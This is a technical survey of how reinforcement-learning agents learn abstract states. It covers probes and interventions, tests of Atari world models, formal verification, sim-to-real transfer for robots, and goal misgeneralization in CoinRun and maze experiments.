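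Zheng and colleagues remove the mixing by looking at how the observations depend on each number. Suppose a robot has ten sensors, six of which respond only to the cup and four only to the knife. If one number describes the cup and the other describes the knife, there are ten dependencies. If both numbers mix the cup and the knife, each affects all ten sensors, which makes 20. The method searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. They prove that it recovers the individual variables, apart from their order and signs, if the encoder has already found a rotated copy of the latent state, no two variables affect exactly the same set of sensors, and their effects don't cancel out.

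Raw pixels can easily violate the condition about sensors. If the cup and the knife can each be anywhere on the table, the same pixels can change with the position of either one. Even after perfect separation, someone still has to find out which number represents the cup.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a known variable from the abstract state. The simulator's privileged state supplies the correct answers, so the team can store some images, run the encoder and train a probe in minutes. A linear probe computes a score w·x for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. Here x is the abstract state and w is a list of learned weights for that answer. Rotating the abstract state does not change what a linear probe can predict, because the weights can rotate too. The probe can therefore find the cup's position even if every number in the abstract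 state mixes several variables.

A probe can score well on a variable that the encoder has dropped. Suppose half the stored images of the two rooms show the agent in the left room without the key, a quarter show it there with the key, and a quarter show it in the right room with the key. A probe for the key can then be right 75% of the time by detecting only the room. Testing the probe on left-room images alone would reveal this. So would having the simulator place the agent in the right room without the key, which never happens in a normal trial.

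A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself, so even an encoder that copies the image unchanged would pass almost any test with a large enough probe. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by keeping their probes small and training others on the raw observation for comparison.

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had trained for 250 million steps and had no world model. Its network had three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and updated them three times before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent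 would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". A probe that used only one layer's 32 numbers for the square had 160 weights.

For most squares the correct answer is "never". If that holds for 90% of them, a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it over the five answers. The same probe would have an average F1 score of about 0.19.

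The probes on the agent's internal state far outperformed those on the raw observation. Both questions concern the future, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. Across the whole grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded routes became more accurate. In some levels, the agent appeared to start with a short route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one.

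Probes have two limits that better training can't remove. They find only variables that someone thought to look for, and they show that information is present, not that the policy uses it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) raised the second limit in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, about the chess program AlphaZero. They tested whether the program used a concept by amplifying it inside the network and watching whether the program's moves changed.

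### Interventions

An intervention changes the abstract state directly while the observation stays the same. In the two rooms, one could take an abstract state in which the agent has no key and add the direction that a probe associates with having the key. If the policy uses this direction, the agent should walk to the door instead of fetching the key. If the agent still goes for the key, the policy may ignore whether the agent has it or get that information from elsewhere in the abstract state.

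Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test the route of a box. The table gives the share of levels the agent solved by the long route.

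| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Disturbing the network with random weights sent the agent the long way in about 30% of the levels. The measured success rates are well above this baseline, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the routes the probes found. The decoded routes also changed to match the intervention. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the stage when the probes began to work well.

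This case was favourable because the agent received a symbolic description of each square instead of an image, and its internal numbers followed the layout of the grid, so Bush and colleagues knew where to look. With an encoder that mixes everything into one list of 1,024 numbers, researchers would not have that guidance. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether agents of other designs learn to plan in other environments. Any intervention can produce an abstract state that no real observation would produce, and the agent's reaction to such a state is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

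### Decoded images

A sequence of decoded images shows what a world model predicts will happen. People could use these images to spot most of the rope robot's bad plans before it moved.

But a second network produces the images from the abstract state, so they can misrepresent what the state contains. Since the agent never reaches the right room without the key, this decoder will draw the key there even if the encoder has dropped it. The decoder can also leave out an object as small as the key even when the abstract state includes it. In either case, a probe for the key can show whether the abstract state records it.

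The result of a check also depends on which policy chooses the actions. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the world models of five agents: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, STORM and Simulus, which predicts images as sequences of tokens. The predicted images looked consistent when each agent's own policy chose the actions. But errors appeared in all five models when a separate policy, trained in the real game, played inside each one for 512 frames.

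The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model, and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's. The ball and paddle interacted in impossible ways in TWISTER's model, the ball turned around for no reason in Simulus's, and STORM's model failed to respond properly to actions. These are examples, and the same failure could occur in several models. An agent's policy and world model develop together, so the policy mostly visits situations that the model predicts well. A demonstration video made with the agent's own policy is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate. Running an outside policy in the model is a harder test, and so is having a person play inside it, as was done with Dreamer 4.

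### The frozen-model test

Watching images reveals errors but not how much they matter. Lu and colleagues measured this with a frozen-model test.

1. They trained each of the five agents in the usual way, with 100,000 actions in the real game. The agents' scores were similar to the published ones, or better.
2. They froze the final world model, so that it could no longer change.
3. They trained a new policy from scratch inside the frozen model, using the agent's own learning method and no real play.
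4. They scored the new policy in the real game over 20 trials.

In Pong, the return is the difference in points, so it lies between −21 and 21. Random play gets about −20.7. The last column covers the 26 games of Atari 100k.

| World model | Agent's own policy in Pong | New policy from the frozen model | Games in which the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
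| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

Four of the agents were winning almost every point, yet no new policy trained in their world models learned to win. The loss varied greatly between games. With TWISTER's model, the score fell from 43,675 to 722 in *Up N Down*, but only from 1,223 to 1,164 in *Bank Heist*. STORM's frozen models did worst. The new policy scored exactly zero in 13 of the 26 games, including *Crazy Climber*, where random play scores about 10,800. This fits the poor response to actions that Lu and colleagues saw in Pong. If a model predicts much the same future whatever the agent does, training in it does not favour useful actions over others.

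Lu and colleagues suggest that normal training does not need a reliable world model. The model may serve mainly to produce extra training data close to the current policy's behavior. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the model, it soon takes the same actions in the real game, and training on the new data corrects the model, which cannot happen if the model is frozen.

To test whether a lack of fresh data explains the gap, the researchers froze the world models at different points in training and let the existing policies continue to learn. As expected, policies got worse with DreamerV3 and DIAMOND. They declined less with TWISTER and did not get worse with Simulus, while STORM's results went up and down with no clear trend. The lack of fresh data therefore explains only part of the gap.

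The analysis by Zhang, Guan and colleagues suggests another cause. A model learns the effect of an action only if the recorded policy sometimes varied that action in the same state. If the variance of the action around its usual value is 0.01, and the model's estimate of the effect of a one-unit change is off by e, the mistake adds only 0.01e² to the average training loss. When a new policy changes the action by a full unit, the squared error is e², a hundred times larger. A strong Pong player tends to make the same move in the same position, while a new policy starts by trying every move. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the results of Lu and colleagues, and the proofs by Zhang, Guan and colleagues cover only linear dynamics with bell-shaped noise.

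Lu and colleagues trained each agent and each new policy once. The spread they report is across the 20 trials of each policy, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. This is a serious weakness for conclusions about a single game, but it matters less for the overall pattern, because the new policies did worse in 93 of the 104 comparisons outside DIAMOND.

A low score also doesn't show which part failed. The encoder may have dropped something, the world model may predict badly from good abstract states, or the policy may not have explored enough. Researchers can test the encoder alone by freezing only the encoder and training a new policy on its outputs in the real simulator. Dreamer 4's policy did improve inside a frozen world model, but conditions were easier because the policy started out imitating human play and had to stay close to that behavior.

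The test takes about as long as training a policy again. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, DreamerV3 took just over four hours per game to train and about two and a half hours to test. For DIAMOND, training and testing together took more than 16 days per game, so all 26 games would have taken over a year.

### Making the model attend to the ball

Many of the visible errors in Pong involved the ball, which covers very few pixels. Lu and colleagues therefore added a loss for the ball alone:

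(sum of squared errors over the ball's pixels) / (number of those pixels).

The division makes the loss independent of the ball's size. If an object covers four pixels of a 64 × 64 image, leaving it out adds about 0.001e² to the average error over the whole image, where e is the error per pixel. In the new loss it adds e², about a thousand times as much. Even with a weight of 0.01, the smallest Lu and colleagues used, the added penalty is about ten times the original. After people had labelled a few examples, an image segmentation program marked the ball in the stored frames.

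They trained each world model three times with the extra loss and three times without it, always on the same 100,000 recorded steps. They then froze the models and trained new policies on the predicted images, using the same learning method for every model.

| World model | Pong return without the ball loss | With the ball loss |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
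| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Four of the five models improved, by 6 to 12 points. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the new loss and kept the one with the best return on this same test. TWISTER's results also varied widely between runs. STORM did not improve, which makes sense if its main fault is its response to actions. All the policies remained far from 21, so the ball was only part of the problem.

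### Formal verification

Tests on a sample of trials can miss a rare failure. Model checking, a standard method for verifying software and hardware, uses a complete table of states and transitions to calculate the probability of an event, such as a robot entering an unsafe region before a trial ends. A neural network that acts on continuous observations has no such table, so Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) learn one in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*.

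The method starts from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Using data from running this policy, it trains an encoder that outputs a string of bits, a world model over those strings, and a new policy that imitates the original. Some bits are reserved for facts the check needs, such as "unsafe". The program copies these facts from the environment instead of learning them, so the encoder can't merge a safe state with an unsafe one. A model checker then calculates the failure probability in the learned model.

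Whether that result also holds in the original environment depends on how closely the two behave alike. Delgrange and colleagues use a graded form of bisimulation, which measures the largest difference between two states in any property of a certain family. On average, the distance between a state and its abstract state is at most

(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ).

L_R is the average error in the predicted reward, and L_P is the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next abstract state. Both averages are over the states that the new policy visits. The method uses samples to estimate upper bounds on L_R and L_P that hold with high probability.

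Delgrange and colleagues applied the method to five standard control tasks, in which the agent observes between two and eight numbers. For CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, 512 abstract states were enough, while the abstraction for LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land, had 16,384. The calculated failure values were between 0 and 0.07, but they are discounted with γ = 0.99, so a certain failure at step 200 would count as only 0.13. The true failure rates may therefore be higher.

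The bound is much weaker than one would expect from these values. For LunarLander, L_R is at most 0.021 and L_P at most 0.131, which gives a bound of about 15. The other four tasks give bounds between 39 and 68. Two failure probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so at this discount factor the bound places no useful limit on their difference. For a more informative, direct comparison, Delgrange and colleagues ran the new policy in the original environment and compared its average return with the value calculated in the model. The difference was 0.04 for LunarLander but 3.7 for CartPole.

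The guarantee covers only the new policy, so the team would have to deploy that policy instead of the original. The environment must also be ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every part of it. Restarting after each trial can satisfy this condition. For two individual states with the same abstract state, the bound is multiplied by the sum of their 1/ξ values, where ξ is the fraction of steps the policy spends in a state. If it spends one step in 1,000 in each, the bound is 2,000 times larger. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare situations, which can include the dangerous ones. Delgrange and colleagues also found it laborious to imitate policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots. None of their tests used images.

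### Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

All these checks need someone to decide what to look for, such as a key, a ball or an unsafe region, but a network may also rely on distinctions that people have never named. AlphaZero is a good place to look for such distinctions because it learned chess only by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Much of what it learned is still familiar, as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network.

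Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, let z⁺ be the network's internal numbers along the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ the numbers along an inferior one. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v that satisfies

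v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

and has the smallest possible sum of absolute values, which leaves most of its entries at zero. Such a direction represents something that the preferred plan has more of. They also searched for directions that represent something the preferred plan avoids.

Schut and colleagues tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from each candidate direction. They chose a version that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They discarded the 97.6% of candidates for which this training did not improve its play. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because the network's activations on human games could describe them about as well as its activations on AlphaZero's games. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

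Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one example, AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, while most players would continue an attack on the enemy king.

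| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from choosing AlphaZero's move 25% of the time to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

The result suggests that people can learn some of a network's concepts from examples, but it does not show that they learned these particular ones. Schut and colleagues point out that the solutions may have just encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The study had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, which would have tested this. It did include such a comparison for earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated the concept than from random ones. Few other projects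 could recruit world champions as students. The method also does not describe the concepts in words, so Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions, which they warn may not capture the full concept.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues also found evidence, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, that strong play and human concepts can diverge. They studied an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without searching, and trained probes to detect six textbook ideas, such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The researchers conclude that the network moves away from human concepts as it gets closer to choosing a move.

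Another possible explanation is that the last layers, which only have to produce a move, discard information that earlier layers have already used. Lomasov and colleagues did not intervene on the network, so they can't tell whether the human concepts in the early layers affect its play. Their probes were also less accurate on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, with a drop of 4 to 11 percentage points for the best type of probe. Lomasov and colleagues attribute this drop to memorised patterns, but they trained those probes only on ordinary chess, so the probes themselves may have failed to adapt.

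If the network's later layers do work better without human concepts, forcing them to keep such concepts could make the network play worse. Measuring this effect would require training the same network with and without that constraint, which neither chess study did. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison in Pong, where emphasising a human concept raised the returns of four models out of five. But they knew in advance that the ball mattered, and they could mark it in an image. They note that the method doesn't extend naturally to the rules of a world, which have no pixels to mark.

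## When a learned abstraction carries over to new tasks and to the real world

When an agent learns an encoder, a world model and a policy together, one can fail while the others still work. If someone repaints the walls of the two rooms, the encoder may mislabel every image, but the world model's table of which cell leads to which is still correct. If the goal moves, only the policy is out of date. Whether an abstraction transfers therefore depends on what changes: the goal, the appearance of the environment, its layout, or its dynamics (how states respond to actions). Moving from a simulator to a physical robot usually changes at least the appearance and the dynamics.

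### A new goal

Suppose the goal in the right room moves from the top right corner to the middle of the top wall. An encoder that labels each combination of cell and key still provides everything the agent needs to rewrite the rewards in its table and solve it again without another trial, as in the method of Biza and colleagues. An abstraction that keeps only the best action had two labels for this room, "right" for the first nine columns and "up" for the last. To reach the new goal from the door, the agent has to turn upwards partway along, in a cell with the same label as its neighbours, so a policy with one action per label never reaches it.

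An abstraction that suits many goals can still lack information that a particular goal needs. Suppose a new task rewards the agent for picking something up while the picture on the wall shows a ship, one of the 100 pictures. The agent gets one attempt per 500-step trial. An agent that receives the whole image can wait for the ship, which appears in 99% of trials. If the encoder dropped the picture, the abstract state is the same with and without the ship, so the agent succeeds in 1% of attempts however long its policy trains. Changing the policy or the world model can't restore the missing information. The team then has to retrain the encoder on images, and must collect new images if it stored only abstract states.

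An agent can use one world model of objects for many goals. In *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025) gave an agent a ready-made description of the items in its environment and their attributes. Without a task reward, the agent learned how those attributes change, and it could then plan for new goals without training another policy. However, a new goal can lead the agent into states that its model predicts poorly. In the Pong experiments described earlier, the frozen world models did not work for new policies even though the game's goal had not changed.

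### A new appearance

Roy (2019), in *Learning Feature Extraction for Transfer from Simulation to Reality*, treats a change of appearance as a change of renderer, the function that turns the true state into an image. A game engine is one renderer and the physical world is another. The actions, rewards and transitions stay the same, so only the encoder has to change. If a new encoder maps the new images to the same abstract states, the agent can keep its world model and policy.

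Sometimes an encoder still works in a new setting without retraining. VIBES, for example, worked with new background videos because the backgrounds had varied during training. If a simulator always draws the same grey floor, the encoder isn't trained to treat a wooden floor the same way.

Domain randomisation adds this variation on purpose. The simulator changes colours, textures, lighting and often physical properties such as friction from trial to trial, so that the real world may fall within the range the agent has practised on. This requires no real data, but it takes a lot of simulation. Roy cites OpenAI's work on a robot hand, where training took about 3 years of simulated experience in a single version of the simulator and about 100 years with randomisation. The designers also have to guess which properties will differ between the simulator and the real world.

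A GAN can instead train a generator to make each simulated image look real, using a discriminator that compares the results with photographs. Nobody has to label the photographs or pair them with simulated images, so collecting them takes little work. But the discriminator checks only whether images look like the photographs, so a translated image can pass while showing a different state from the original. Suppose the agent holds the key in 10% of the simulated images and 50% of the photographs. To match the photographs exactly, the generator has to add a key to at least 40% of all the images. The agent would then learn to head for the door when it doesn't have the key.

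Randomisation fails when the real world lies outside the chosen range, while the risk in image translation is that it alters a detail the task depends on. Roy compared a GAN with two kinds of autoencoder, but only on a simulated pole-balancing task, which gives little evidence about physical cameras. Recent experiments have mostly compared randomisation with methods that collect some data in the target environment.

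### A known floor plan and unfamiliar images

A robot may have a building's floor plan without knowing what any of the rooms look like. Liu, Misra and colleagues (2022) call such a plan an abstract simulator in *Provably sample-efficient RL with side information about latent dynamics*. It models the latent states and how actions change them, but not the observations. Their algorithm, TASID, uses this simulator.

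1. The program computes a cautious policy in the abstract simulator. It assumes that up to a fraction η of actions will go wrong in the worst possible way, so the value of a state is (1 − η) · max Q + η · min Q, where the maximum and minimum are over actions.
2. The agent collects trials in the target environment. An inverse model learns to infer, from the images before and after each step, which action would explain the change.
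3. The program replays the inferred actions in the abstract simulator to work out the current state, and the agent takes the cautious policy's action for that state.

Suppose η = 0.1 and a short route passes beside lava. If the best action there is worth 0.9 and the worst −1, the state is worth 0.71. On a longer route where the best action is worth 0.8 and the worst 0.78, the state is worth 0.798, so the cautious policy takes the longer route.

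The number of trials needed is at most proportional to

H³ · |A|³ · ln(|F| / δ) / [ε · (1 − 2η)²],

where H is the length of a trial, |A| the number of actions, |F| the number of candidate inverse models, δ the allowed probability of failure, and ε the allowed loss compared with the cautious policy. The number of latent states doesn't appear, because the agent has to recognise only the effects of its own actions.

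This saving depends on strong assumptions. The abstract simulator must have no randomness, and it must share its states, actions and starting point with the target environment. The target must deviate from the simulator less than half the time, and each deviation must look as if the agent had taken a different action. The target must also be a Block MDP. The fixed starting point is important. In the forest example of Amortila and colleagues, a random starting tree was enough to make known dynamics almost useless.

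Liu and colleagues tested TASID on a combination lock with ten actions, misleading rewards and a 10% chance of slipping. TASID solved a 40-step lock after 100,000 trials. PPO solved only the five-step lock within 500,000 trials, with or without domain randomisation, even though the randomisation included the true kind of image. With an exploration bonus, PPO solved locks of up to 20 steps, but domain randomisation made this version worse. In a grid with noisy images, making the map ten times taller didn't noticeably reduce TASID's return.

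These tests are favourable because both environments satisfy the assumptions. TASID also tracks its position by counting moves from the start, so one wrong inference can make that position wrong for the rest of the trial.

### A new layout

If the door between the two rooms moves up by two cells, many of the old labels become misleading. An agent "in the cell at the end of row three" could previously go through the door, but now it faces a wall. The label "door directly to my right" still means what it did before. Portable symbols build on this difference by describing the world relative to the agent or an object instead of a map.

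The method of Konidaris and colleagues learned symbols that referred to positions in one environment, so the agent had to relearn them whenever the layout changed. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2020) extended this method to learn symbols from what the agent's sensors detect around it.

Agent-centred symbols are not enough for planning. For example, a robot with skills for moving along the corridors of a building learns three symbols: a dead end, a junction with a wall and a junction with a window. Each corridor leads to a particular junction, but all the dead ends look alike, so the skill "inward" seems to lead from a dead end to each kind of junction with a probability of 50%.

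To resolve this, the agent numbers each relevant place. A portable rule then has blanks for these numbers, as in "'inward' leads from dead end X to junction Y". In a new building, the agent keeps the rule and learns only which X goes with which Y, by running skills and counting where they end. James and colleagues prove that the symbols and place numbers are enough to calculate the probability that any plan of skills will run to completion. The proof requires that where a skill ends does not depend on where it started, or that the agent can divide the starting states into groups for which this holds.

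Putting coordinates and sensor readings into one description would keep the agent's rules from carrying over to new levels. For example, the agent might learn that it can climb down a ladder when it is standing on top of one at a certain position. In the next level the ladder is somewhere else, so the rule doesn't apply.

James and colleagues measured the saving in samples, where a sample is one run of a skill, in two simulated domains with ten tasks each. In one, a rod slides and turns between blocks. In the other, the Treasure Game, an agent uses ladders, levers and keys to reach treasure.

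| Domain | Samples for a new task without transfer | Samples after earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rod and blocks | about 600 | about 330 after two tasks |
| Treasure Game | about 1,600 | about 900 after four, 700 after seven |

Portable symbols roughly halved the number of trials needed for a new layout. Most of the remaining trials went to learning the links between places, which was slow because the agent explored at random. The agent could then use each finished model to plan for 100 different goals, whereas a method that learns only policies would need 1,000 policies for the ten tasks.

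The accuracy requirement was modest. A model passed once it gave known good plans an average probability of 0.75, and each plan had only two skills. If the probability fell at the same rate per skill in longer plans, a ten-skill plan would have a probability of only 0.24. The skills also had to exist already and work in every layout.

### Symbols for objects

Agent-centred symbols don't record that two doors are the same kind of thing. *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) assigns two objects to the same type if every skill, such as "open", has the same effect on both. The agent can then use one rule for all doors instead of a separate rule for each. In a task with three stackable blocks, this reduced 30 rules to six.

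A harder test used five Minecraft tasks, each with five rooms but with doors and objects in different places. The shortest plan in one task needed 28 skills. The agent learned its symbols from images of the objects. The rule that the agent can open a closed door when standing in front of it carried over to new tasks, but the agent had to relearn which door was at which location. With each new task, it needed fewer new rules and fewer samples, and the number of samples approached the minimum needed to visit every relevant place.

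The agent received each object's image separately, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have found the objects in a full scene. Types can also reflect gaps in the data. In a crafting game, the agent put some materials in a separate type only because it never saw them used for crafting in its 20 trials. Its planner would not consider those materials in a new task that requires them.

*Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) describes a program that repeats the process to build several levels of abstraction. The program finds important states in the learned model, creates longer skills that reach them, and learns new symbols for those skills. Plans become shorter but less certain at each higher level. In the Treasure Game, these hierarchies reduced the number of trials needed for later tasks, although results varied widely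 between runs.

### New dynamics

When the dynamics change, the encoder can still identify the right cell, but the world model predicts the wrong next cell. Skills can reduce the effect of such changes on a plan. If the robot's wheels slip more than before but "go through the door" still ends on the other side, a plan in terms of room and key remains valid. For a policy of single moves, the effect is measured by how much return the policy loses.

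Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, answer this by extending bisimulation distance to states in two different MDPs. For a state s in the simulator and a state s′ in the target environment, the distance is

d(s, s′) = max over a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ · W₁(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a)) }.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, computed with d itself as the distance between states. The best possible returns from s and s′ differ by at most d(s, s′).

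To transfer a policy, a map f assigns a simulator state to each target state, and the agent acts in s′ as it would in f(s′). In any target state, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

[2 / (1 − γ)] · D + [(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)] · L,

where D is the largest distance between a target state and its assigned simulator state, and L is the policy's largest loss in the simulator. The result assumes that both environments have the same actions and discount factor, and that f is available. A variant also allows different actions. With images, f is the encoder's job.

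The bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose the only change in the two rooms is that the door sticks on 1% of attempts and leaves the agent where it was. From the cell beyond the door, the goal is 11 moves away. With γ = 0.99, the distance between the two versions of the cell in front of the door is at least 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.009. The first term of the bound is then at least 1.8, although no return can exceed 1. The old policy actually loses nothing compared with the best policy, because trying the door again is the best action when it sticks.

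Measuring the distance is also impractical for all but the smallest problems. Tao and colleagues give a formula for how many samples of each state-action pair are enough to estimate the distances to a given accuracy. For 200 states, γ = 0.99, rewards that differ by at most 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ samples per pair. Their bound on the loss held in tests on random environments with 20 states and discount factors up to 0.9, where an earlier measure of similarity sometimes underestimated the loss. The bound is a sound way to reason about which differences matter, but a team that needs a figure for the loss would do better to run the policy in the target environment.

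### Correcting a simulator that leaves things out

Unlike TASID's floor plan, which had the right states, a simple robot simulator may lack some of them. In *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, Deng, Li and Hanna (2026) simulated NAO, a small two-legged robot, as a point with a position and a velocity. The real robot's state has 30 dimensions, including its joint angles. A NAO that is walking steadily and one that is about to stumble after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity, but the same command will move them differently.

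The abstract state is therefore not Markov in the real world. In symbols,

P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ) ≠ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where x is the abstract state. Earlier steps carry information about the missing variables. Suppose the robot moves 10 cm per step when steady but 4 cm just after a sharp turn, and half the recorded steps from some abstract state follow such a turn. A correction that receives only the current abstract state will settle on 7 cm and be wrong by 3 cm every time. With the previous steps as input, it can predict 4 or 10.

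Their method, ASTRA, learns such a correction.

1. The robot records some trajectories, and a program converts each real state into an abstract one.
2. For every recorded step, the program puts the simulator into the same abstract state and runs the same action. This gives pairs of what the simulator predicted and what actually happened.
3. A recurrent network summarises the history as a list of numbers z. It learns to predict the real reward, the next z and the real next abstract state.
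4. A policy trains in the corrected simulator, with z as its input. On the robot, a second encoder computes z from the real history.

Deng and colleagues tested the policies on a physical NAO in two tasks, walking through a maze and kicking a ball into a goal. Each method had three training runs and 20 trials per run.

| Method | Maze | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Policy straight from the simulator | 27% | 7% |
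| Random noise and scaling of actions | 33% | 12% |
| COMPASS, a stronger form of randomisation | 50% | 40% |
| Learning from the real data alone | 17% | 5% |
| NAS, a history-based correction that predicts only the next abstract state | 53% | 37% |
| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

History clearly helped, and so did the simulator, since policies trained on the real data alone performed worst. ASTRA's lead over COMPASS with the ball is less certain, because COMPASS's success rate varied by 25 percentage points between runs. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, ASTRA succeeded in 40% of trials. That fell to 29% without the reward prediction and 35% without the prediction of the next z. NAS, which makes neither prediction, succeeded in 27%. The reward prediction seems to matter most, perhaps because it makes the summary keep the information needed for the task.

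The correction needed a moderate amount of real data. For the NAO maze, 50 recorded trajectories were enough, which the researchers rotated and shifted to make 200. In the simulated maze, going from 150 to 300 trajectories improved success by less than 10%. The correction still helped when the researchers lengthened the four-legged robot's legs by a quarter. ASTRA's policy then succeeded in 65% of trials in a simpler maze, compared with 21% for the uncorrected policy.

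History cannot make up for everything a simulator omits. Deng and colleagues trained policies for a simulated humanoid in three simulators with different amounts of detail. In the crudest, which left out the arms and torso, policies from direct transfer and both forms of randomisation fell within 63 steps. ASTRA's policies stayed up longest, but adding the missing body parts helped every method. ASTRA also needs a known map from real to abstract states. On the NAO, existing software supplied positions and velocities, so the experiments tested neither an encoder learned from images nor whether a GAN would have handled a change of appearance better than randomisation.

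### Features that always occur together

The failures described so far appear when something changes, but another kind of fault is present from the start, and tests in the original simulator can't reveal it. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

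During training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" described the same behaviour. An encoder that recorded only the end wall would have met every criterion for merging states, because the coin and the wall never varied independently. New levels from the same generator would have the same pairing, so the agents would score well on those too. Even a probe for the coin could succeed by detecting the wall. The agents' behaviour on the changed levels doesn't show whether the encoder dropped the coin or the policy didn't use it. A probe trained on levels with the coin in random places would help to determine which happened.

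Training can produce a policy that follows the wrong feature even if that feature and the right one sometimes occur apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse whose cheese is nearly always in the corner of a maze. Let α be the share of training levels in which going to the corner and going to the cheese require different behaviour. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best average return can therefore produce this policy whenever α ≤ ε. With α = 0.001, a test of 100 random levels has about a 10% chance of including one that exposes the fault.

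Domain randomisation doesn't solve this if the simulator draws levels from a fixed distribution in which the levels that would expose the problem are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead choose levels by regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return on that level. A policy that always sends the mouse to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so an adversary that selects high-regret levels keeps placing the cheese elsewhere. They prove that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy's return is on average at most ε below the best possible under any distribution of these levels.

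The guarantee requires near-perfect training, a simulator that can produce the revealing levels, and a reward that is correct in those levels. In experiments with randomly generated grids, ordinary domain randomisation produced policies that pursued the wrong goal. Current regret-based methods produced such policies less often, but still did so sometimes.

Researchers have more recently tried to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes where the object's colour and shape always occurred together. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, for example one of the right colour and one of the right shape. Each of the 108 agents faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair.

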